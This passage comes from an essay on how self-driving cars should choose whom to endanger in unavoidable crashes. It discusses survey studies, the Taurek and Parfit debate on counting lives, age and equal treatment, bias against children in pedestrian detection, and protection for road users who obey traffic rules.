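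Both studies asked participants to imagine being in the car. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) also asked people to imagine being the pedestrian or an observer. They ran four online experiments in Germany, each with 312 to 388 participants. Two experiments set one passenger against one, two, five or ten pedestrians, and the other two set one pedestrian against the same numbers of passengers. They tested each design first on students and then on an older, more varied panel.

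In all four experiments, people who imagined being the passenger were least willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who imagined being the pedestrian were most willing. But people in every role became more willing to sacrifice someone as the number of lives saved rose. In the panel experiment with one passenger, most people in the passenger's role would have the car sacrifice them to save two or more pedestrians. Most students in the pedestrian's role would have the car hit them to save several passengers. The German code is less flexible, because it forbids sacrificing people who did not help create the risk.

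With one person on each side, most participants chose to sacrifice the passenger, except for panel members who imagined being that passenger. In the American study, only 23 percent approved of the sacrifice. But that study asked whether the sacrifice was right, while the German study asked which of two people should die, so comparing them cannot show whether Germans and Americans differ.

People might claim to be willing to die for others because it sounds noble. Mayer and colleagues tested this in a fifth experiment, in which 1,380 people imagined being a single pedestrian facing a car with five passengers. Of those asked directly, 41.0 percent wanted the car to sacrifice the five to save them. Another group could answer without revealing their view. They read a statement that the car should sacrifice the five alongside another, such as "I was born in November or December", and reported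 only whether they agreed with exactly one of the two, or with both or neither.

The researchers did not know anyone's birthday, but German statistics put the share of people born in those months at *p* = 0.158. If a share *π* of the group want the car to save them, the share who answer "both or neither" will be

*πp* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *p*)

If 57 percent give this answer, for example, *π* is about 0.40. This method's actual estimate was 40.1 percent, almost the same as from the direct question. About 60 percent therefore seem sincere in choosing to die for five others, at least in an imagined crash. A rule that sacrifices the other 40 percent needs some justification besides the majority's preference.

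### Taurek's case against counting

The American philosopher John Taurek argued that numbers alone do not justify saving more people over fewer. In a 1977 article, "Should the Numbers Count?", he imagined having a drug that six people need to survive. One of them, David, needs all of it, while the other five need only a fifth each. Taurek held that if all six are strangers, nobody has a duty to save the five just because there are more of them. He would flip a coin to give each person a 50 percent chance. According to *A New Taurek Problem*, he would do the same if the choice were between one person and 500.

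*Taurek's Three Arguments*, a set of university lecture notes, divides Taurek's case against a duty to save the greater number into three parts. The first assumes that you may save David instead of five others if you merely know and like him. Liking someone wouldn't usually cancel a duty to save the five, so there was probably no such duty.

In the second argument, David owns the drug. Most people think he may take it and let the five die. Taurek adds that if a person may do something for himself, someone else may help him do it. If so, a stranger who has the drug may give it to David.

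Taurek's third argument questions whether the deaths of the five would be worse than David's, as a duty to save the five would require. He asks for whom they would be worse. They are worse for each of the five, but David's death is worse for David, and nobody experiences five deaths. The lecture notes compare this with a museum fire, where it makes sense to save five beautiful paintings rather than one because paintings are valuable things. Taurek thought that helping people means taking up each person's point of view, and that adding up their losses treats them like the paintings. *Why the numbers should sometimes count* (Sanders, 1988) takes up the same contrast between a loss to a person and the loss of a person, and argues that numbers are always relevant and may sometimes be decisive.

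### Parfit's reply

The British philosopher Derek Parfit replied a year later in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978), arguing that David's permission to save himself belongs only to David. Philosophers call this an agent-relative permission because it depends on who is acting. David may give priority to his own life because it is his. A stranger who gives David the drug is not saving her own life, so she cannot appeal to the same permission.

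Parfit supports this with an example. Most people think you may save your own arm instead of a stranger's life. If that permission applied to everyone, a third person could save your arm and let the stranger die, even though she would lose nothing by saving the stranger. Few people would accept that. Parfit answers the argument about friendship in a similar way. If you love David, his death would be a terrible loss to you, which may explain why you are allowed to save him instead of the five, but if you only slightly prefer him, perhaps you should save the five.

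Parfit also rejects the claim that losses cannot add up across people. A person can sensibly think that fifty headaches would be worse for her than one migraine, because she would suffer more in total. If fifty people each have one of those headaches, they suffer about as much between them. None of them feels the total, but a person who has fifty separate headaches never feels them all at once either. Taurek could reply that the total has no moral importance, but Parfit sees little reason to agree, since this would mean that a million people in pain is no worse than one.

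Parfit concedes that flipping a coin would give David a chance, which is worth having if nothing is lost by it, but he thinks other considerations outweigh this in the case of David and the five. He claims that saving the larger number does treat people equally, because each person counts for one and more people therefore count for more. Taurek can reply that an equal chance also treats people equally. Both agree on equal concern, so they need a further argument to decide whether it requires counting people or flipping a coin.

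### Counting without adding

Contractualists have a particular interest in finding such an argument, because they consider objections from one person at a time and so seem to have no way to give a group extra weight. Scanlon, following an argument by the American philosopher Frances Kamm, tried to show that the number of people can matter without adding their claims together. Suppose a rescuer can save either Anna or Ben, and their claims are equally strong. Now Clara joins Ben's side. If the rescuer still treats the choice as a tie, Clara can object that her life is given no weight. Anna has no equally good objection to counting Clara, since the rescuer has already weighed Anna's claim against Ben's. Scanlon concludes that the rescuer should save Ben and Clara.

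A defender of the coin would answer that it doesn't ignore Clara, because it gives her the same 50 percent chance as everyone else. *Saving People and Flipping Coins* (2009) discusses this two-against-one case and calls the idea behind the coin the Equal Greatest Chance principle. The British philosopher Michael Otsuka made a different objection, that Clara's claim defeats Anna's only when combined with Ben's, so Scanlon has added claims together after all. Others propose a lottery in which the rescuer draws one of the three names and saves that person's group. Ben and Clara would have a two-in-three chance of surviving, so Clara's presence would make a difference, but Anna would still have a chance.

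The dispute matters more for cars when injuries differ in severity. The meta-principle refers to the total number of casualties, which normally includes the injured, so a car that followed it literally would kill one person to prevent two broken arms. Taurek's critics don't accept this. Parfit thinks we ought to save a stranger's life rather than another stranger's arm, and his view is compatible with a rule that preventing a much greater harm to one person takes priority over preventing any number of much smaller harms to others.

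One way to apply such a rule is to compare people's losses in pairs and avoid the largest single loss. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) shows a problem with this method through an example with three people, Tom, Dick and Harriet. In the table, higher numbers mean a person fares better. The first two rows come from the paper, and the third completes the pattern.

| Path | Tom | Dick | Harriet |
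|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |

If the car takes A instead of B, Tom loses 2. If it takes B instead of A, Dick and Harriet lose only 1 each, so the rule favours B. By the same reasoning, it favours C over B, since Dick would lose 2 under B, and A over C, since Harriet would lose 2 under C. A driving system that compared its paths two at a time would therefore rank each path below another and have no best choice. Adding up the scores avoids this, because all three paths tie at 6. *Don't Count on Taurek* also concludes that ignoring numbers leads to inconsistent choices, and treats this as a good reason to reject Taurek's view.

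### Harming one person to save others

Even if Parfit is right, he has shown only that a rescuer should help more people rather than fewer. A car that swerves into someone harms that person, so Foot's distinction between duties not to harm and duties to help matters here. She thought that a doctor with a scarce drug should give it to five patients who each need a little rather than to one who needs all of it, but must not kill one patient to give his organs to five others, although in both cases five people would live and one would die.

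The British philosopher Fiona Woollard defends the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. In *The New Trolley Problem* (2023), she describes Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he reaches a hospital quickly. In one case, a boulder blocks the road, and he can move it only by pushing it down a slope, where it will crush a trapped man called Victor. In another, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it with his car, but he would then reach the hospital too late. In both cases, Bob survives only if Victor dies. Yet most people think that Bob may drive on in the second case but may not push the boulder in the first. Woollard argues that the cases differ because pushing the boulder intrudes on Victor's body, which belongs to Victor.

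On this view, a person standing safely beside the road can object to the car bringing the danger to him, regardless of how many others that would save. Thomson eventually came to think that even the bystander at the railway switch may not turn the trolley. In a 2008 article, she argued that a bystander who would not give up her own life to save the five may not make the man on the side track give up his. Her argument is awkward for participants in the American surveys, who approved of a car that sacrifices its passenger but did not want to be that passenger.

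Thomson's argument does not extend to Foot's tram driver, who will kill someone on either track. A self-driving car resembles the driver more than the bystander, because the car itself will hit people if it stays in its lane. Woollard warns against simply carrying over such verdicts from people to machines. The car is the immediate agent, but philosophers disagree about whether it is an agent in any moral sense. The engineers are moral agents, but they act long before the crash. Woollard thinks the distinction may still matter for cars, and that how it applies depends partly on what kinds of cars people build and on what terms society allows them on the roads.

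### Two people ahead, one to the side

Suppose an empty car cannot stop in time for two pedestrians on a crossing. It can stay on course and hit them, or swerve onto the pavement and hit a bystander. All three are adults, nobody has broken a traffic rule, and anyone the car hits will die.

A utilitarian would have the car swerve, since one person would die instead of two. Her answer can change if the deaths are uncertain. If each pedestrian has a 40 percent chance of dying and the bystander a 90 percent chance, staying on course causes 0.8 expected deaths and swerving causes 0.9, so she would have the car stay in its lane. She might also want cars to keep off pavements if people would otherwise feel unsafe on them.

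Taurek would not count the number of people on either path as a reason to choose it. Instead of flipping a coin, as he proposed, the car's software would use a random number generator to give each of the three people a 50 percent chance of being spared. But *Taurek’s Three Arguments* interprets him as accepting duties not to harm as well as duties to help, so he could also hold that the car must stay in its lane because the bystander has a right not to be harmed.

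Deontologists disagree about whether a car may swerve towards one person to save more people. If the car is like Foot's driver, it may swerve. If the bystander has a stronger claim than the people already in danger because he is safe on the pavement, the car should stay on course. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* proposes a Kantian standard under which a car should follow duties of justice rather than duties of virtue such as kindness, so the question of rights takes priority over helping more people.

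Contractualists can reach either answer too. Scanlon's tie-breaking argument favours swerving, because the second pedestrian's claim would otherwise make no difference. But the bystander can object both to dying and to being drawn into the crash, while the pedestrians can object only to dying. Contractualists can also use an argument the German commission considered, that nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. If each of the three people is equally likely to be in any of the positions, each has a two-in-three chance of dying if the car stays on course and a one-in-three chance if it swerves, so all three have reason to choose swerving. Mayer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had reasoned this way became more inclined to save the larger number. The argument is weaker for someone who spends most of her time on the pavement and rarely crosses a road, because she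 is more likely to be the bystander.

Ordinary drivers seem less troubled by driving onto the pavement. Faulhaber and colleagues expected participants to protect a person there, because people on a pavement are not taking part in traffic and count on being safe. They set one adult on the pavement against two to seven in the road. Most participants drove onto the pavement at every group size, and did so more consistently when there were three or more people in the road. This is good evidence of what people would do in the stay-or-swerve case, but it does not answer the objection that the bystander has a right to be left alone, because nobody asked participants about that.

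The theories do all accept steering when the car would otherwise hit all three people and can hit just one of them. That person would have died anyway, and the other two survive. Even Taurek can accept this, because steering is better for two people and worse for nobody. The theories disagree when the only way to save more people is to kill someone who would otherwise have lived.

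## Should a car treat everyone alike or spare children first?

Under the meta-principle of equal treatment, a driving system should ignore age. Users of the Moral Machine, however, spared the young rather than the elderly about three times out of four, a preference that rule 9 of the German code forbids a car to act on. Tang and colleagues draw on both the experiment and the code, so two of their four sources contradict each other about age.

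The contradiction would disappear if users did not want cars to favour the young and chose to spare them only because the website required a choice.

### Letting people answer "equally"

Two psychologists at the University of North Carolina tested this explanation in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020). They surveyed 1,174 people in the United States and 1,178 in the United Kingdom, in samples that roughly matched each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity. They asked eight questions about how to program self-driving cars, covering every Moral Machine factor except humans versus pets. They randomly gave 1,129 people only two answers to each question, such as killing elderly people to save children or the reverse. The other 1,223 could also answer that cars should treat the lives of both groups equally.

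*Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) compared people who could only choose whom to save with people who could also choose equal treatment. The first group's preferences closely matched those of Moral Machine users. For example, 87.7 percent chose to save women rather than men. In the second group, 97.9 percent wanted cars to treat men and women equally, and 77.3 percent wanted equal treatment regardless of age. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about the number of lives.

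The gender figures show how misleading a forced choice can be. People were assigned to the two groups at random, so about 98 percent of the first group would presumably also have preferred equal treatment. If those people had tossed a coin to choose between men and women, only about 51 percent of the group would have saved women. More did, so many people who reject a rule favouring women evidently still chose women when forced to.

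Bigman and Gray ran a second study, with 843 Americans, to test whether people liked the third answer simply because it did not mention killing. The reworded answer said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and status (84.7 percent), and 61.1 percent chose it for age. The main exception was lawfulness, which Bigman and Gray class as a personal feature. For that, 53.1 percent wanted cars to spare people who obey the law over people who break it.

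In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars they would allow on the road. One decided using only structural features, such as how many people were at risk. The other also considered personal features, including age, gender and status, and 89.9 percent rejected it. This is weak evidence about age alone, because someone who wanted cars to spare children but not to rank people by gender or status also had good reason to reject the second car.

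Bigman and Gray also ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made users choose between sparing Black people and sparing white people. The averages might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

### The Moral Machine team's reply

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, published in the same issue of *Nature*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues from the Moral Machine team accept that the method affects the result, but argue that the new survey was itself biased. Its first two answers described a killing, while "treat equally" sounded purely positive. Fewer people would choose the same policy if it were described as having the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

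They point out that Bigman and Gray's own rewording had a large effect. Between the first study and the second, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, including about 16 points on age. Support for treating men and women equally fell by only about five points.

Awad and colleagues also argue that Moral Machine users could have ignored age. The options in each dilemma differed in at least one other way, so users could decide by the number of people or the traffic light instead. If millions had done this, the age effect would have been close to zero. The results for gender give this argument some support. Gender made little difference in the Moral Machine, where users usually had something else to go by, but a large difference in Bigman and Gray's forced choice, where participants had nothing else.

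Still, the age effect of 0.49 could arise even if just over half of users ignored age, so it does not show that most users wanted cars to consider it.

The team's best evidence comes from an optional page of sliders, where users could ask for both sides to be treated alike. Each slider started at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the 13 decisions they had just made, so it did not always start in the middle. Of those who saw the page, 585,531 people (more than 99 percent) moved at least one slider.

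On the sliders, users still strongly preferred to spare young people, humans, larger groups and those who cross legally. The most common answer was to treat both sides alike on gender, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and swerving. Users clearly departed from their earlier choices only on social status. They had tended to save people of higher status in the dilemmas, but on the sliders they mostly asked for equal treatment. Awad and colleagues think the dilemmas revealed an implicit bias that users would not want a car to act on. Bigman and Gray had made a similar argument about personal features in general.

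The sliders have weaknesses as a test of views on age. A starting position away from the middle may influence where people leave the slider, and this one was based on only a few decisions about each factor. The team therefore repeated the analysis using only people who had moved the slider in question, and found the same pattern. But these people were still volunteers who had just answered 13 dilemmas about who should die. Bigman and Gray's samples are much better evidence of what the British and American public think.

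Although the two teams disagree, both found that people do not want cars to favour anyone for their gender, fitness or social status. Their results do not settle the question of age.

### Equal treatment needs a decision rule

A car instructed to treat people equally could still steer in several ways. Suppose a woman is in its path and a man is in the only other lane. The car could stay on course, choose at random, or always swerve right, all without considering gender. But staying on course would kill the woman every time this situation arises. Paulo and colleagues therefore prefer the term "impartiality", which they take from the philosopher Bernard Gert. A choice is impartial with respect to gender if gender has no influence on it, even if the people involved have unequal chances of survival.

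In one study, 102 people considered three dilemmas: a child or an elderly person, a man or a woman, and a doctor or a homeless person. Participants could save either one or choose an impartial rule. Depending on the version of the dilemma, this rule was to stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim from one crash to the next. When the rule was to stay on course, 76 percent chose it, compared with 67 percent for random choice and 61 percent for alternation.

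Participants chose an impartial rule in 74 percent of answers about the doctor and the homeless person. The table compares their answers on gender and age with those in Bigman and Gray's first two studies.

| Wording of the impartial answer | Chosen for gender | Chosen for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
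| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

As the answer became more explicit about what the car would do, support for ignoring gender barely fell, while support for ignoring age dropped from a large majority to a minority. Paulo and colleagues warn that the different wordings make the age figures hard to compare, and 102 people is a small sample. Still, the pattern suggests that people's opposition to using gender is firm, and that many who favor treating young and old equally in general will make an exception for a child.

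We should also treat the popularity of staying on course with some caution. In another example from Paulo and colleagues, a mother and her child are both in the car's path. The car can save either of them by swerving left or right, but it kills both if it stays on course. They suggest combining rules in this case, so that the car first rules out the path that kills two people and then chooses at random between the other two.

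### Children, adults and the elderly

Nearly all of this evidence compares children with elderly people, so it cannot show whether people want to protect children in particular or the younger of any two people. The Osnabrück experiment, in which 189 people steered a virtual car through fog, also compared adults with both groups. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 90 percent saved the child, whether the other lane held an adult or an elderly man. When the choice was between an adult and an elderly man, 72 percent saved the adult.

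Bergmann and colleagues distinguish equal treatment, which rules out any distinction by age, from equal consideration, which gives everyone's well-being the same weight. Equal consideration can favour a child because the child has more years left to enjoy. They conclude that the participants' choices match equal consideration.

The figures only partly fit that explanation. Suppose the child is 8, the adult 40 and the elderly man 75, and all would otherwise live to 85. The child has 32 more years to live than the adult, and the adult has 35 more than the elderly man. Someone who compared remaining years would favour the child over the adult about as strongly as the adult over the elderly man, and would favour the child over the elderly man more strongly still. But participants favoured the child by the same margin over both men, and much more clearly than they favoured the adult over the elderly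 man. They seem to have given children a special status. Some may also have mistaken the elderly man for a younger adult, as participants sometimes did in the similar study by Sütfeld and colleagues.

Participants also considered the risk of injury. They tended to save a kneeling man, whose head would be nearer the front of the car, over a standing one. The share who saved the child fell from 90 to 79 percent when the alternative was a kneeling adult.

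The experiment does not answer Bigman and Gray's criticism, because the drivers had to hit someone and could not ask for equal treatment. Bergmann and colleagues do not claim that the experiment settles what cars should do. They use reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two agree, and conclude that the two do not agree on age. The drivers' choices conflict with the German code, and the drivers might be less comfortable with age distinctions in society at large.

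### Reasons to count age

One argument for sparing children is that they usually have more years to lose. For a utilitarian, this is a reason to prefer the child if nothing else differs. But a car that added up lost years would break the principle of minimising casualties. If everyone lived to 80, a ten-year-old would lose 70 years and three 60-year-olds would lose 60 in total, so the car would kill the three adults to save the child. It would also have to favour women over men and rich people over poor people, because women and rich people live longer on average. Someone who rejects these distinctions but still wants to spare children needs another argument.

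The fair innings argument, which the British philosopher John Harris examined in *The Value of Life* (1985), holds that everyone should have the chance to live a reasonable span, perhaps 70 years. Dying before then is an injustice as well as a loss, while anyone who has lived longer has had a fair share. On this view, a ten-year-old has a stronger claim to be saved than a 75-year-old, but not than a 40-year-old, who hasn't had a full innings either. The health economist Alan Williams later proposed a graded version that gives people more weight the further they are from reaching a normal lifespan, so it would put the child first in both cases.

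Age also differs from gender and race in that most people are young and later old. A rule that favours the young can therefore benefit each person early in life and disadvantage them later, so that it treats everyone alike over a whole lifetime. The American philosopher Norman Daniels defended some age limits in health care on similar grounds. A contractualist might find this attractive, but people who are already old when self-driving cars arrive could reasonably object that the rule would disadvantage them without ever having benefited them.

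Other arguments start from children's vulnerability and limited responsibility. Young children misjudge speed and run into the road without looking. German traffic law requires drivers to slow down and be ready to brake near children, elderly people and anyone who needs help. Elderly people are also more likely to die when a car hits them. Vulnerability is therefore a good reason for a car to drive carefully around both groups, but a weaker reason to choose between them in a crash. Limited responsibility is a reason not to blame a child for running out against a red light, but it does not give a child a stronger claim than a pensioner when both are crossing on green.

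### Reasons to ignore age

The main argument against sparing children first is that a person's right to life does not weaken with age. In its 2006 judgment on hijacked aircraft, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that human life has the same protection however long it is likely to last. The state could not shoot down such an aircraft even if its passengers had only minutes to live. If having only minutes left does not weaken a person's claim to protection, it is hard to see how having only ten years left could.

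Harris describes a related argument that everyone who wants to go on living stands to lose the same thing, the rest of their life, and that a 75-year-old can value it as much as anyone. A utilitarian would reply that some people still lose more than others. The two sides disagree about whether the law should compare lives by how much good they still contain or treat each person's claim to life as equal.

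Discrimination law supports equal treatment less clearly for age than for gender or race. Bergmann and colleagues note that the German constitution does not list age among its forbidden grounds for discrimination, although the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights does. Laws also set minimum ages for driving and voting, and pensions start at a fixed age, but these rules distribute opportunities and money and do not determine who dies.

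Mrinalini Kochupillai, Christoph Lütge (a former member of the German ethics commission) and Franziska Poszler raise a broader human-rights objection to the Moral Machine in *Programming Away Human Rights and Responsibilities?* (2020). They accept that the experiment collected valuable data about people's intuitions, but argue that basing global rules for cars on its findings would violate human dignity and basic principles of human rights law. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the German code and court decisions in support.

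Their objection is strong against anyone who would program cars to follow the survey results. Rights protect people from majorities, so a majority's willingness to sacrifice the elderly cannot justify a car that does so. The objection is weaker against the fair innings argument, which does not depend on what most people prefer. Human rights law also treats age as relevant in some contexts, since the Universal Declaration entitles children to special care and assistance. A government could provide this by lowering speed limits near schools, without having cars rank people by age.

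### Whether the car sees children at all

A car that ignores age when it chooses a path can still be more dangerous to children if its cameras detect them less reliably. At 50 km/h, a car that detects someone half a second late travels another seven metres before it starts to brake. Treating everyone alike therefore also requires detecting everyone equally well.

The best-known measurement of this problem comes from *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which found a gap of 20.14 percentage points between the shares of children and adults missed by pedestrian detectors, programs that find people in camera images. The researchers ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Two annotators labelled the clearly visible pedestrians as children or adults by their appearance. The researchers counted a pedestrian as missed if no box drawn by the detector overlapped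 enough with the person's true position.

On average, the detectors missed 43.89 percent of children and 23.75 percent of adults, a gap of 20.14 percentage points. They missed children about 1.85 times as often as adults. The ratio was much higher for some of the better detectors. Faster RCNN missed 26.06 percent of children and 5.24 percent of adults, so its miss rate for children was about five times as high.

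All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. The overall gap is reported to two decimal places, but it is less precise than that because only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children. The gap was 22.45 percentage points by day and 25.48 at night, although only about 70 of the children appeared in night images. Both gaps are larger than the overall one because a larger share of adults than of children appeared at night. Detectors miss more people of every age at night, so this raised the adults' overall miss rate more.

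Li and colleagues think size is a likely cause of the gap in detection between children and adults. Children take up fewer pixels, and the detectors tended to miss small figures. If so, a more balanced set of training images may not close the gap completely.

The same study's finding on skin tone changed between versions. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* reported, from an earlier version, that detectors were just over 7.5 percent more accurate for light-skinned pedestrians. In the later version, the detectors missed slightly more light-skinned people, but the average gap of 0.44 points was not statistically significant. Only one of the four datasets had skin-tone labels, and it included 789 darker-skinned pedestrians. The gender gap was also small overall, at 1.19 points, but at night the detectors missed 36.57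 percent of women and 33.20 percent of men.

More recent work suggests treating all such percentages with care, because a miss rate depends on how confident a detector must be before a detection counts. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. One of them, ALFNet, missed 7 percent of pedestrians when every guess counted, and 61 percent when only guesses with a confidence score of at least 0.75 did. The detectors were worse at detecting people from the side, which is how a pedestrian crossing the road usually appears to an approaching car. The researchers studied posture rather than age, but they cite earlier research in which detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults, a smaller ratio than in Li and colleagues' data.

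These figures don't measure how likely a car is to hit a child, because a car takes many images per second and may also have radar or laser sensors. But more images may not make the gap between children and adults harmless. If a detector had five independent chances to see each person, at Li and colleagues' average rates it would miss a child all five times in about 1.6 percent of cases and an adult in about 0.08 percent, a ratio of more than 20 to one. The real ratio could be quite different, because successive images are far from independent, and a child who is hard to see in one is usually hard to see in the next.

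People who disagree about whether a car should spare a child before a pensioner can agree that it should detect both in time. For this, engineers have to consider age when they test the system, by labelling children in test images and checking how often it fails to detect them. This is compatible with rule 9, which prohibits distinguishing between victims in an unavoidable accident but does not prohibit measuring who is at greater risk of being hit.

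A car that detects everyone equally well may still drive differently around different people. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) introduces a test of whether vehicles controlled by general-purpose AI models show racial or gender bias in deciding whether to stop for a pedestrian, as studies have found human drivers do. Cars make these decisions far more often than they face unavoidable collisions, and a car that stops less often for some people treats them unequally even if it never hits anyone.

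## Should people who obey the traffic rules be protected first?

Unlike age or gender, crossing on red is an action a person could usually have avoided, so it is a more plausible reason for treating people differently. The fourth meta-principle relies on this reason. As Tang and colleagues state it for two lanes, if the pedestrians in one lane have broken a traffic rule and those in the other have not, the car must be more likely to hit the rule-breakers.

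The principle can mean that a lawful road user has a stronger claim not to be harmed, so a car may not make her bear a danger that someone else created (the claim reading). It can also mean that a rule-breaker deserves less protection (the desert reading). The two readings can give different answers when nobody else is at risk. Suppose a man is crossing an empty street on red, and the car can miss him only by scraping a row of parked cars. On the claim reading, the car should scrape them, as it would for anyone. On the desert reading, his life counts for less, and if it counts for little enough, the car would hit him rather than damage the parked cars.

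### Where the 86 percent comes from

Tang and colleagues base their "societal consensus" on a single survey result from Liu, Luo and Sheng's *Applying AVWEWM to ethical decision-making during autonomous vehicle crashes* (2024). The three engineers, who work in Nanchang, China, wrote 116 dilemmas and collected 1,006 valid questionnaires from teachers, students and their relatives, all over 18. They received 15,090 answers, or about 130 for each dilemma. In one dilemma, a little girl is crossing on red straight ahead of the car, and an old lady is crossing on green in the lane it could swerve into. Respondents could choose only whether the car should go straight or swerve, and 86.36 percent had it go straight and hit the girl.

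With about 130 answers, the random error is roughly six percentage points either way, too small to put the majority within this group in doubt. The result is also striking because most of the respondents otherwise preferred to protect the young. But sparing the old lady also meant staying on course, which many people like because it avoids choosing between victims. Liu and colleagues report no mirrored version with the old lady straight ahead.

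Their other data suggest that staying on course is not the whole explanation. They analysed 1,048,575 answers from the Moral Machine. An Excel sheet holds exactly that many rows below its header, so they may have used only part of the file. Users had the car swerve in 74.8 percent of cases when the people ahead were crossing legally, and in 19.9 percent when they were not.

A more serious problem is that respondents in the survey of a Chinese university community could not choose equal treatment. When Bigman and Gray gave Americans that option, only 53.1 percent wanted cars to favour people who obey the law. The surveys differ in country and wording, but together they do not show a consensus.

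The survey is no better a guide to how much lawfulness should count. Liu and colleagues calculated the weight of each factor with a method that gives more weight to factors that vary more between dilemmas. Traffic law ranked below the number of people (0.17 against 0.196) when they used only the features of the dilemmas, but above it (0.248 against 0.102) when they also used the respondents' choices. The first model matched the majority's choice in 34 of 40 test dilemmas and the second in 35, so the test gives little reason to prefer either. At least eight of the test dilemmas were also used to build the models, because the researchers took 84 dilemmas for building and 40 for testing from a total of 116.

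### Jaywalking in richer and poorer countries

The Moral Machine covers far more of the world. Awad and colleagues sorted countries into three large groups and found the preference for people crossing legally about equally strong in each. Across individual countries, the preference was stronger where income per person was higher and where the rule of law, measured by an index of the quality of rules and institutions, was stronger. Both findings can be true because each group mixes different kinds of country. The Eastern group, for example, includes Japan and Taiwan as well as Indonesia and Pakistan.

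Awad and colleagues suggest that people in poorer countries with weaker institutions see more rule-breaking and less punishment for it, and so become more tolerant of pedestrians who cross illegally. This is plausible, but they do not claim to have established the cause. Rich countries tend to have strong institutions, so the two influences are hard to separate. Road design could also matter. In a city with few marked crossings, people may cross illegally because they have no good alternative, and residents could condemn reckless pedestrians without thinking that most jaywalkers are reckless.

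Awad and colleagues conclude that the German rule against sacrificing people who did not help create the risk may not suit every country. But that rule concerns who created the danger, and a person can create danger without breaking any law. Tolerance of jaywalking is therefore weak evidence that people would reject the rule.

### Responsibility for the danger

The philosopher Antti Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, gives the most developed argument for considering how people behaved. In his main example, three students race home from a party, jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver cannot stop, and she can miss them only by steering onto the footpath, where a man called Sven is walking back to work.

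Kauppinen thinks she should not steer towards Sven, even though three people may die instead of one. The students are liable to the harm, meaning that they have lost their right to be protected from it through their own choice. He stresses that they do not deserve to die. But someone must now bear the risk, and it would be unfair to make Sven bear it for the sake of their fun.

In a second example, the three are marathon runners. Misleading signs send them off the closed route, and they jump a barrier in front of a car. They too have caused the danger, but they could not have known they would. Kauppinen holds that their rights are intact and that the driver should steer towards a lone pedestrian to save all three. In his view, people are responsible for a dangerous situation only if they acted voluntarily, could have known that their action might create it, and could have done something else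 at reasonable cost.

Traffic law matches these conditions poorly. The runners may have broken a traffic rule without becoming liable. The passenger of a well-maintained self-driving car has broken none, but Kauppinen considers him slightly liable because he chose to travel in a machine that can endanger others. If the car goes out of control and must either hit a sunbather in a park or fall into a ravine, Kauppinen thinks it should by default fall into the ravine. The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argue that the passenger is not responsible, because he did the same as every other user and was only unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck may excuse the passenger from blame, but it is still fairer for him to bear the harm from his own choice than for the sunbather to do so.

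*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) implements a similar idea in software. The algorithm takes traffic violations into account when distributing risk, but it also assigns every motorised road user, however well they behave, a small responsibility that depends on their vehicle's mass.

A contractualist can support Kauppinen with what Scanlon calls the value of choice. People have a weaker objection to a harmful policy if it gave them a real chance to avoid the harm. The students could have walked home, while Sven had no reason to expect a truck on the footpath.

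### What road users may expect

People also rely on one another to follow the rules. A pedestrian steps out on green because she expects the cars to stop, and a car that swerves into her to save someone crossing on red violates that expectation. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), uses such expectations in ordinary driving. A car that has priority may drive at normal speed on the assumption that pedestrians will stay on the sidewalk. It must still brake if a pedestrian steps out at a safe distance, but under the model it is not responsible if she steps out too close for it to stop in time.

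D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, treat driving as a social contract whose terms are set out in law. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for American state traffic laws, requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian, regardless of its other provisions. A jaywalker is therefore still owed protection. The car may exceed the speed limit or leave its lane to avoid him, but not if that would breach its duty to someone else. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* applies this to someone who runs a red light. The car should do everything physically possible to avoid him "without dragging anybody else into it".

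This supports the claim reading, but not quite the principle Tang and colleagues propose. Suppose the brakes fail, a pedestrian crossing on green is straight ahead, and a jaywalker is in the next lane. Tang and colleagues would have the car swerve into the jaywalker. D'Amato and colleagues would not, because he is not part of the original conflict and the car owes him the same care. Kauppinen's account could support either answer, because the jaywalker has blocked the only free path but could hardly have foreseen a brake failure. In the Chinese dilemma, the rule-breaker was straight ahead, so the 86 percent figure is not evidence that people would swerve into one.

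### Death as the price of jaywalking

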